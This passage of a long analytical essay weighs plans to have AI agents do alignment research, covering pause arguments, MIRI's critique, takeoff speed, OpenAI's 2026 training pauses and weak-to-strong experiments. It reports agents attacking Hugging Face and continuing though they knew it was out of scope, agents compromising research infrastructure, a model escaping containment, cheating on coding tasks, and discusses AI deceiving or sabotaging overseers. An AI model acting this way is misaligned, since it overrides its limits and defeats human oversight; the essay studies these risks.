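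There may be no clear point at which to stop. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects AI to improve continuously but unevenly, with large productivity gains for safety and capabilities researchers alike. He expects no "buffer" between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. The agents of 2026 fit this picture fairly well, because companies use them for research while selling similar models to the public. If Barak is right, a developer can't count on recognising the sweet spot when it reaches it, which makes "hurry, then stop" an even worse plan. Going more slowly throughout would still give people more time at each stage.

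### Why automation still needs restraint

Automated researchers also need time to run experiments and find out that their first ideas were wrong. Carlsmith therefore argues for restraining capabilities even if AI does most or all of the alignment work.

He acknowledges that if safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, people would die in every year spent waiting for it. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year of delay is worth it as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold depends on whether one counts the lives of people alive today or the survival of civilisation. He thinks researchers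 could easily cut the risk by more than this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

That calculation assumes everyone obeys the pause. But algorithms keep improving, and governments find that progress much harder to monitor than large data centres. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, since a tenfold gap is about 3.3 halvings. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. The rate could also change, because a pause might slow algorithmic progress and automated AI research might speed it up.

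A realistic pause might therefore last only a few years. If alignment is hard, that is probably too short for human researchers, but it might be long enough for a great many automated ones. This is why Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want to stop all AI development indefinitely and give up on technical alignment work. He wants any pause to allow alignment research on real models, including research by AI, and to include a way to approve each new level of capability once the evidence is good enough.

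He acknowledges that governments couldn't easily arrange this. He is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country, which could hold competing companies to the same standard. But between countries, inspectors might leak secrets about the models they check, and enforcement could concentrate power dangerously or give authoritarian states an advantage. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort.

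If no such agreement is reached, Carlsmith finds it hard to say what a careful company should do. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down now, but he thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

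## The case that the plan defeats itself

Carlsmith's plan depends on a sweet spot in which AI is good enough to transform alignment research but can't yet overpower people. The plan's harshest critics don't think this sweet spot exists. They think an AI that could solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned, so developers would have to solve the problem before they could safely use the AI to work on it.

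The best known of these critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 11*, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions that the chapter answers.

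Critics of the plan argue that because the best human researchers don't know how to align a superintelligence, an AI that works it out must be more creative and a better strategist than those researchers. Such an AI could also deceive its supervisors and escape their control, so people couldn't rely on its work unless it was already aligned. A weaker AI would be safe to use but wouldn't get much further than people have. They also argue that there won't be time to work up gradually from weak helpers to strong ones, because AI that can do research will soon improve itself past the point where anyone can control it.

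Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book. But you could see that a model is plotting something and still not know how to build one that isn't. For that, they write, "You'd need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses".

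### Whether alignment needs a genius

MIRI's pessimism starts from how alignment research is done today. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by MIRI staff responding to a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, paraphrases a colleague's view that researchers rely on trial and error, guesswork and "a long list of shallow patches", and seldom find the root cause of a fault. The colleague thinks doing much better would take a new understanding of how intelligence works. The colleague's estimate of how much progress people and non-superhuman AIs could make during a race is "basically none".

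The colleague expects a slightly superhuman AI to do one of four things. It might admit that it is stumped too. It might realise that helping isn't in its interest, and refuse or sabotage the work. It might be confidently wrong and lead people into disaster. Or it might visibly get nowhere.

This list leaves out an AI that solves part of the problem and can show that it has. The agents built by Chen and colleagues did that in 2026 for faults that have public benchmarks. MIRI would presumably count their methods as more patches, and that may be fair, because a training method can make a model deceive people less often without anybody learning why it deceived them.

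A lot therefore depends on whether alignment is one deep problem or many shallow ones. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* compares it to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels will clear a site that is all sand, but no amount of human-level labour will get through bedrock underneath. The writer expects bedrock, and gives the example of guaranteeing that an AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

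By contrast, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers need agents they can trust with machine-learning projects lasting about a year, rather than a genius, and that they can run thousands of these agents together. This fits Carlsmith's view that much alignment research resembles ordinary science.

In some kinds of research, but not all, many competent researchers can make up for a lack of brilliant ones. A thousand competent chemists can test a million compounds, for example. But MIRI compares the state of alignment research to alchemy, and more alchemists wouldn't have turned lead into gold. Alchemy did eventually become chemistry, partly because people kept doing experiments, but it took centuries.

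### Whether useful and dangerous abilities arrive together

Even if alignment research doesn't require genius, it may require a worrying combination of abilities. To judge whether a future model would deceive its makers, a researcher has to understand machine learning, human motives and what a clever adversary would try. An AI that understands all this knows a good deal about how to deceive its own makers.

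OpenAI's agents showed this on a small scale in 2026, when they proved able both to help with research and to attack Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that agents recognised nobody had intended the attack and carried on anyway. One agent wrote that the exploit was out of scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

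Still, the critics' argument requires a very dangerous AI, and one that can break into a company can't necessarily defeat everyone who would try to stop it. Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people can make power harder to get. Cheap, fast models could check an agent's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice, and better security could stop it from copying itself to computers outside the company. So far, AIs that can help with research have also been able to do real damage, but not to take over.

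Critics reply, with good reason, that companies don't behave as the safeguards assume. MIRI's staff remember people spending years debating whether a superintelligence could break out of a sealed computer. When powerful models arrived, companies rushed to connect them to the internet. If a helper is safe only under close guard, someone has to guard it, and that takes time that a company in a race doesn't want to spend.

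### Whether a trustworthy helper presupposes the solution

A critic commenting on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accuses it of assuming what it sets out to prove, because if people had an AI they could trust with a year of research, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The critic adds that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks.

The essay defends the plan by distinguishing two standards of trust. An AI passes the "god emperor test" if it would leave democratic institutions in charge even when it could do whatever it liked, a test most people would fail. A research helper has to meet a much lower standard, which is to follow instructions on projects that closely resemble the ones it trained on. It then helps to build a slightly more capable and more trustworthy successor, and the process repeats, much as Superalignment planned.

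For this to work, weaker systems must be able to supervise stronger ones, and the essay suggests two ways. Many agents that can each manage a twelve-month project could work together to grade one twenty-four-month project. Or an agent could collect hard forecasting questions from the past, hide the outcomes from its successor and mark the successor's predictions against them. The agent can look up the outcomes, so it doesn't need to be able to predict them itself. This works for forecasting, but questions about how a superintelligence will behave have no outcomes to look up.

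*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* sets a similar standard. If the agents work about as earnestly as human researchers, the situation is no worse than if people had done the research. This is plausible for a single researcher, but thousands of copies of one model share the same faults, whereas human colleagues tend to have different ones. The copies may also encourage each other to misbehave. The agent in the Hugging Face incident knew it was out of bounds and gave its peers' conduct as a reason to go on.

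A small chance of failure at each step can also add up over the generations. The commenter imagines that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. The chance that it survives ten steps is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance that it survives thirty-four is about 50%. These figures assume that nobody repairs a failure, but supporters of the plan expect each generation to correct some of the previous one's faults. The commenter doubts this because in computer security, programmers constantly patch holes but new features keep opening more.

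MIRI's most forceful argument is that an AI's good behaviour before it is able to win is poor evidence of what it will do once it can. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines someone who thinks a general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is big enough. Until then, the general may have behaved well only because a coup would have failed.

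Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect such a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI that could kill everyone. But the story of the general depends only on there being a first day on which a coup would succeed, and that day comes even if progress is perfectly smooth.

The story shows that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but not that the AI would fail it. It also applies more to some stages of the plan than to others. Agents doing alignment research under guard can remain far too weak to win. The risk comes when people use the agents' work to justify building a system they couldn't stop. The story is a strong reason to be wary of that last step, but a much weaker reason not to use AI helpers before then.

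### How long the interval would last

An AI that is safe and useful as a helper may not stay at that level of capability for long. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* gives several reasons why takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could be fast. Computers are fast, and developers are building many of them. Each improvement that AI makes to AI makes the next one easier. In the board game Go, systems that learned by playing against themselves reached superhuman strength within days or hours. A new algorithm might take a model straight to superhuman ability in one training run, before anyone had automated AI research. Even a slow takeoff, as MacAskill describes it, would last only months to years.

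MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10–20%. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who probably did most to popularise the idea of a gradual takeoff, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. MIRI's staff report that in 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and that he lost the bet.

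Go is a poor guide to the speed of AI research. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won, but training a frontier model takes months and an enormous number of chips. Automated researchers who think a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for some of their experiments, which would slow takeoff.

The same waiting slows down alignment research, so even a slower takeoff may not leave time for much automated safety work. As an invented example, suppose the interval lasts six months and AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, but a fifth of the work still has to happen at the old speed because someone must check a result or wait for an experiment. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/50), or about 4.6, so the six months yield a little over two years' worth of research. Infinitely fast AI researchers would raise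 this only to two and a half years. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests, more hopefully, that a year of automated work might equal more than ten years of human work, but it says that research in which each step depends on the last might speed up less.

As of 2026, AI systems already do research tasks that would take skilled people days, yet nobody has built a superintelligence. So there is some interval between AI that is useful for research and AI that is unstoppable, and any prediction that AI would skip it was wrong.

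But the agents' tasks were well specified, and people still decided what was worth working on. A working year is roughly 250 times as long as a working day, so an agent that can manage projects lasting one to three days needs another six to eight doublings before it can manage a year-long one. Nobody knows whether agents will still be easy to supervise by then. The rapid rise in success rates that OpenAI reports also suggests that the period when AI is both useful for this research and controllable may be passing quickly. So far, the agents have shown that AI can do the easier parts of alignment research before it becomes uncontrollable, but not that it can do the harder parts.

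Because a fast takeoff is dangerous, MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress is good at the moment, although he says he flip-flops. If AI research starts to accelerate itself earlier, there are fewer chips in the world, and the shortage of computing power slows the process. Society also starts paying attention to AI sooner. This is one of the few arguments for hurrying that doesn't depend on rivals, but it gets weaker as companies build more data centres.

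A long interval would help only if companies spent it on alignment. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* gives a reason to doubt that they would. AI companies already assign a small percentage of their human employees to alignment research, and it isn't obvious why they would assign human-level AIs any differently.

### A bad plan on any forecast

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the plan without taking a position on any of these disputes. It argues that a company that intends to have AI solve alignment is admitting that it doesn't expect to solve the problem itself. The company doesn't know how hard the problem is, it proposes to use a method nobody has tried, and failure could kill everyone. The writer compares the company to a space agency that can build rockets only out of wood and reports good progress because it has moved from maple to oak.

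This is a convincing case against choosing the plan freely, but, as the writer acknowledges, it is less convincing against a company that believes someone else will build superintelligence with even worse methods. The writer complains that companies don't make that argument, and wants them to say that the plan is frighteningly risky, that they are following it only because they see nothing better, and that they would support a worldwide halt. OpenAI has partly done this in its admissions about recursive self-improvement, but it still doesn't call its own plan a bad one.

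The critics also suspect that the plan's main effect is to reassure people. Capabilities researchers can tell anyone who is worried that AI will do the alignment work at some unspecified time, whether or not that ever happens. MIRI's staff ask what result would persuade supporters that the plan wasn't working, and how early they would expect to see it. Any developer with a bounded task in mind should be able to answer. Without an answer, a company can keep saying "maybe next year" while it builds stronger models.

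### Halting instead

In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI writes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. The book proposes an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down "any and all AI research and development that could result in superintelligence". As MacAskill reads it, governments would also neutralise rogue data centres if necessary. MIRI's staff say the target is the race to superintelligence, and that self-driving cars and narrow medical AI are separate issues. But general-purpose research agents are on the path to superintelligence, so the treaty would presumably stop companies from training more capable ones.

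MacAskill thinks such a halt is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could do harm. If it stopped only the leading developers, the laggards would catch up, leaving more competitors when the race resumed. He also thinks that calls for a halt put people off more achievable measures. He once tried to win over a potential donor who took the danger seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and considered that a dumb idea.

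MIRI's staff reply that calling a proposal unlikely can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that there is very little downside to saying publicly that the race is dangerous and that stopping would be better. They are right that unpopular policies sometimes become popular quickly. The worry about laggards is harder to dismiss. A treaty that bound everyone would remove it, but only if governments could detect secret projects. MacAskill thinks the option to slow down later would be extremely valuable, so he isn't opposed to restraint as such.

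Großmann criticises the halt on different grounds, arguing that alignment can't be solved once and for all, because people's values change and AI systems affect one another and the societies that use them. If so, a halt that lasts until alignment is solved might never end. But Yudkowsky has elsewhere asked only for good reason to believe that a powerful AI "will not kill literally everyone", and researchers might meet that standard without settling what human values are.

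If the main problem is that takeoff is too fast, the kind of pause Carlsmith favours would let existing agents continue alignment research and create the interval that critics say is missing. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* suggests a milder version, a "Responsible Automation Policy", which would slow companies down between training a model and using it internally. But if only a dangerous AI could solve the hardest part of alignment, a pause would give existing agents more time to work on the easier parts and leave the hardest part to people. On either view, building stronger agents sooner does not make alignment easier.

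## Whether the task has a stopping point

OpenAI and Anthropic give their research agents jobs that end, such as fixing a bug or lowering a model's score for deception. Supporters of automating alignment research can cite these jobs as proof that the work is bounded, while opponents can point to the models still to come. The two sides are talking about different things, because a developer can set separate limits on the job it gives to one agent, on the capability it wants its agents to have, and on its programme as a whole.

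### Jobs, capabilities and programmes

Jobs are the easiest to limit. OpenAI's research intern and the agents that Chen and colleagues built both work on clearly specified tasks. A job with a clear end is easier to supervise because a person can compare the result with the request. An agent can still go outside its job, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

A developer could also decide how good its agents need to be. It might want an AI that can manage month-long alignment projects, and have no use for anything better. OpenAI's research intern had a definition and a date, so it could have served as a stopping point, but OpenAI treated it as a milestone. When it reached that level in September, it announced "strong progress" towards the next one, the automated researcher due in March 2028.

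The programme includes the models, the chips, the staff and the plans for what follows each success. It has an end only if the developer has in mind a point at which it would stop building more capable AI researchers. In its September report, OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, but it doesn't describe a point at which its AI researchers would be capable enough.

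The small size of each job in a programme is not evidence that the whole programme is small. A bricklayer may finish a wall on Friday, but the property company that hired him may intend to keep building indefinitely.

### Fixed, relative and repeating targets

A capability target is bounded if, past some level, the developer would need no more capability to meet it.

The task has a stopping point if its target is fixed, as it is in "build an alignment MVP, then stop." The developer may misjudge how capable an alignment MVP has to be, and may find it very hard to build, but the required capability doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

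Staying ahead of rivals is a relative target. The level of capability it requires depends on what the rivals have built, so the race ends only if they give up, go bankrupt or agree to stop.

If each generation of AI must align the next, the task repeats with every new generation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this process. Human researchers and copies of Agent N look for ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps to assess Agent N+2.

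If Agent N+1 will do alignment research itself, people also need to know whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. They therefore have to look two generations ahead in each assessment. The procedure doesn't specify a last agent, and Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as working up to "an arbitrarily powerful ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Aligning each new agent is a repeating target, and staying ahead of rivals is a relative one. Both go on indefinitely, but a developer can stop pursuing the repeating target without failing, because Agent N+1 needs aligning only if somebody builds it. A company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals fails if it stops and they don't.

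Companies' wording can obscure whether the task has a stopping point. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. OpenAI controls the pace of both, so it can always meet this requirement by slowing capabilities development, even though the wording suggests a race.

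### OpenAI's goals, from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI started with something close to a fixed target. In 2022 it wanted a "sufficiently aligned AI system that can help us solve all other alignment problems". "Sufficiently" is vague, but it implies that some level of alignment would be enough.

The Superalignment goal of 2023 was more definite, and Leike told AXRP that its deadline was mid-2027. Building the automated researcher also has a stopping point, because once OpenAI had one at about human level, it planned to run more copies, which takes more chips but not a more capable model.

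The second half of OpenAI's plan, to "iteratively align superintelligence", was a repeating process. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen the word "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability than AGI. It didn't say how much higher, so there was no last system to align. The plan would have had an end if OpenAI had named a final system, such as the first AI able to run the company's research safely without people.

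The deadline didn't set a stopping point either. OpenAI wrote that if it wasn't highly confident in its solutions by then, it hoped its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately". It didn't promise to stop building more capable models in that case. Superalignment was a time-limited project for one team, while OpenAI's other teams and the remaining four-fifths of its computing power had no such limit.

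By September 2026 OpenAI's goal was an automated AI researcher that could "further progress on deep learning and alignment, enabling iterative improvements". This goal has no stopping point, because there is always a better deep learning algorithm to find, and "iterative improvements" describes a process rather than a result. March 2028 is when OpenAI hopes to have the researcher, not when the researcher's work would be finished.

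Safety conditions, such as the mandatory standards that Pachocki wants, help somewhat. They can stop the work when it becomes dangerous, but they don't define when it is finished. Pachocki writes that the hard part of automating AI research is to keep people involved in "the continued improvement process", and he doesn't suggest that the process ends.

### The defence argument

Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. How capable a defender needs to be depends on the attackers.

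The task could come to have a stopping point in some fields. If programmers can prove mathematically that a piece of software is free of a certain kind of flaw, even a more intelligent attacker won't find one there. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests that AI could radically improve the world's computer security by verifying enough code in this way. A defender could then define what finishing the task requires, and might find that existing models can do most of it.

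But Pachocki is also worried about pathogens and manipulation, and nobody can prove that a person can't be tricked. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that defenders can use new models to patch software before attackers get access to those models. They think the equivalent for biology looks much harder. If stronger models arrive faster, biological risks could even get worse, because there would be less time to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures.

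The defence argument supports a programme with a stopping point only where defenders can specify the protection they want and check that they have it. Securing a country's power grid against a list of known attacks meets this condition, but defending against the dangers posed by other AI meets it only if somebody also limits the other AI.

### Whether alignment could be solved for good

Alignment research could stop if someone found a scalable solution, meaning a method that keeps working however capable later models become. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that alignment may have such a solution, whereas capabilities research probably consists of finding better and better algorithms without end. The critic he was answering agreed that scalable solutions probably exist, but was more worried that superintelligence would arrive before anyone found one.

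A scalable solution resembles mathematical induction. To prove that something is true of every whole number, a mathematician shows that it is true of the first one, and that whenever it is true of a number, it is also true of the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, researchers have to establish the step from one agent to the next again for every generation. With a scalable solution, they would establish it once. They would still have to check that each new model met the method's conditions, but this needn't take a brilliant researcher.

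This is the best case for a stopping point, and it is possible, but nobody has such a method and there are reasons to doubt that one is coming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable models have more ways to misbehave, so there are more properties to test for and some kinds of misbehaviour become harder to find. A method that rules out every strategy available to Agent 5 may not rule out a strategy that only Agent 9 could think of.

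In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak doubts that there is a single insight for an AI scientist to discover. He expects safety to resemble computer security, where people have to keep maintaining many imperfect layers of protection. Systems in that field can stay vulnerable long after a flaw is known. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method for checking that files are genuine. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Aviation is now extremely safe, but cutting deaths per distance travelled by a factor of a hundred took about 50 years.

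Barak therefore rejects using AI for safety first and everything else afterwards. He wants developers to spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and other protections at all times. Carlsmith likewise wants restraint at every new level of capability and does not assume that anyone will solve the problem "once and for all".

If Barak and Carlsmith are right, safety work never ends, but the pursuit of capability still could. Inspectors will check aircraft for as long as people fly, and this has never required each new aircraft to be faster than the last. A developer could stop at a certain level of capability and keep spending a fifth of its chips on monitoring for decades. Alignment becomes a reason for more capability only when a developer decides to build another generation, and that decision needs its own justification.

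Alignment research could also end, at least for people, if they fully automate it. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that building the AI that does the research would then be "the last bit of alignment work we do". After that, nobody would be left to correct the process if it had the wrong aims. He doubts that people can do this last piece of work well when they don't understand the situations it has to cover. He still thinks some help from AI is good, and that an automated alignment process is better than nothing if someone is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway.

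Conitzer's argument applies to a complete handover, the final stage of the plan, and not to agents that people supervise. But it shows why "the AI will take it from there" is a poor answer to the question of when the task ends. That answer only identifies when people will stop working on the problem, and they could stop without having solved it.

### What OpenAI did when it had to stop

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI interrupted some of its training, which is evidence of how its programme operates under a limit. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran code in isolated containers during training. It restored the service with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its newest models intended for release.

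Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on August 18, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Some experiments between July 20 and August 6 still used Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, but most of the computing power for these experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

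OpenAI then moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments ahead of other research. It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that cared only about speed would have tried to avoid these measures, but any company whose agents had got into its own infrastructure would have had good commercial reasons to stop and make repairs.

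The events of August are less encouraging. On August 7, OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached "critical" cybersecurity capability, a danger level in its safety policy, and restricted the model to higher-security environments. In the following week, OpenAI's allocation of computing power to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Its allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

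These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total beforehand. If we call their share 100 units, they lost 59 and the other models gained about 50. That was a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they had been using roughly 290 units, and the total fell from about 390 units to about 381. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* accurately says "The compute moved rather than stopped", since a severe restriction on OpenAI's most capable model reduced this kind of training by a little over 2%.

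OpenAI draws much the same conclusion. It writes that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" and "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It adds that people who discuss the pace of AI should also discuss where restricted computing power should go. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures about itself.

The figures cover a single week and one kind of training, and they don't show what the researchers were doing with the other models, some of which may have been alignment research. Moving work from a more dangerous model to less dangerous ones also reduces the immediate risk, which was the purpose of the restriction. But if OpenAI had been pursuing a fixed level of capability for the sake of alignment, we might expect it to have had safety experiments waiting for any chips that became free, and it instead describes researchers finding other uses for them.

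TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after another incident on September 20. According to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI said that it would not restart the affected training run but would begin a new one with more alignment measures, and that it might pause again. Anthropic, which had also had incidents, moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training.

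OpenAI's two pauses in three months show that a leading developer can stop a training run, even an expensive one. This is important evidence against the view that competition makes every pause impossible. But each pause was for a limited task, repairing the safeguards, and OpenAI could resume training once it had done enough of that work. The pauses limited how OpenAI pursued more capability but didn't settle how much capability it wanted.

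### What a bounded programme would need

To give its AI researchers a bounded task, a developer would need to name an end state, a ceiling on capability, a rule for stopping, and someone outside the company to apply that rule.

The end state is the hardest of these to write down. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others were as broad as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes.

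Conitzer thinks the group's conditions varied so much because its members were imagining different futures. In one, AI is a much stronger version of today's and acts mainly through computers. In another, it runs factories and robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. In the most extreme, it thinks in ways that people can't understand, and asking us for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security might be a sensible condition for the mildest future but nearly irrelevant to the most extreme.

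This suggests that a developer could name an end state for a particular system, but shouldn't try to name one for superintelligence in general. For an AI that can manage year-long research projects, the end state could be that independent experts accept a safety assessment of it. Experts could disagree about whether that was the right place to stop, but they would all be discussing the same end state.

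A ceiling would keep the agents at the level this work requires, such as Carlsmith's sweet spot. The ceiling can't be a single number, because models are much better at some things than others. It would have to cover the abilities that matter most, such as breaking into computers and improving other AI systems. The developer would have to test for these abilities during training as well as before release.

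The rule for stopping has to cover what happens to the chips. If a rule had applied only to Astra, OpenAI could have obeyed it in August while the total amount of training barely changed. There must also be a rule for starting again. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before anyone may continue, because a long delay has its own risks and a standard no one can meet may not last.

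Finally, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has reached its own limit, since it has the most to gain from deciding that it hasn't. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to build AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary. An outsider is useful only if they understand what they are approving. Conitzer compares the outsider to a judge who sees that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk" and rarely disagrees. It would be even harder to reject a superhuman AI's assessment that its successor is safe.

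### Pacing

Fist and colleagues made the most detailed proposal along these lines. It followed a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found the word "pace" vague and tried to define it. They proposed that experts first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research.

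The resources could go to research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient. They could also go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers or building new applications. This addresses the problem that OpenAI's figures showed, because it proposes other uses for the chips as well as ruling some out.

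The paper gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is an AI that invents an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. Another is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI does more than a set amount of harm within a set period. A threshold could also depend on how quickly models were improving. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would draw up guidelines after consulting companies and independent evaluators.

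A threshold of this kind is a stopping rule and a temporary ceiling, which the government would help set. Pacing would be a considerable improvement, because it would make the programme easier to slow or stop and force it to spend more on safety at the dangerous moments. But the proposal has no end state. Safety research is meant to solve the problems that stand in the way so that automated AI research can continue, and even a paced version might improve AI much faster than today. According to the proposal, current automation doesn't yet justify using the thresholds, and companies aren't asked to commit to a particular set of guidelines in advance.

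Whether resources go to safety or to wider use also matters. A developer that moved its chips from research to paying customers would temporarily slow its research, but it would earn money to buy more chips. If the reason for pacing is that alignment has fallen behind, the rule should guarantee alignment a share of the resources.

Fist and colleagues think the US could probably enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, though this might disadvantage them against Chinese companies. An international agreement would be harder, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Possible methods include measuring a data centre's power use to infer whether it is training a model, and rerunning a small sample of its computations to check what its operator has declared. None of this technology is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide are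 working on it. Until it exists, governments that want reliable limits on one another would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres, which would also halt the alignment research the limits were meant to protect.

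## Whether AI-made alignment research works and can be checked

A developer that promises to wait until independent experts accept a safety assessment needs research those experts can rely on, and AI agents will probably do more and more of that research. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which its agents did alignment research with little human help. The agents did very well, but they worked on problems where a computer could score every attempt. There is no such automatic score for the claim that a new model is safe. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI-made research on whether a model is safe could convince everyone who reads it and still be badly wrong.

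### A weak teacher and a strong student

Superintelligent AI doesn't exist yet, so researchers study how to supervise it through a substitute experiment called weak-to-strong supervision, which Collin Burns, Leike, Sutskever and others introduced at OpenAI in 2023. A weak model stands in for the human supervisors and a stronger model for the superintelligent AI. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. If the strong model simply imitates the weak one, it will learn its mistakes too, so researchers look for a training method that lets the strong model do better.

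In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described what happened when they gave this problem to a team of agents. They measured success by "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on the true answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

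The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built from Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, access to a forum where the agents shared results, and a server that scored its attempts. They reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 hours of combined running time. The run cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

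The comparison was uneven. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked about 110 hours in total. They were also adjusting other people's methods, and the agents started with code the researchers had written. But the agents' extra hours are much of the reason to automate, since a company can buy another 800 whenever it likes.

The scoring server is a bigger reason for doubt, because it let agents submit as many attempts as they wanted. Wen and colleagues admit that this made the test data essentially validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to grade the winner. Picking the best of many attempts by their scores on the same data inflates the winning score.

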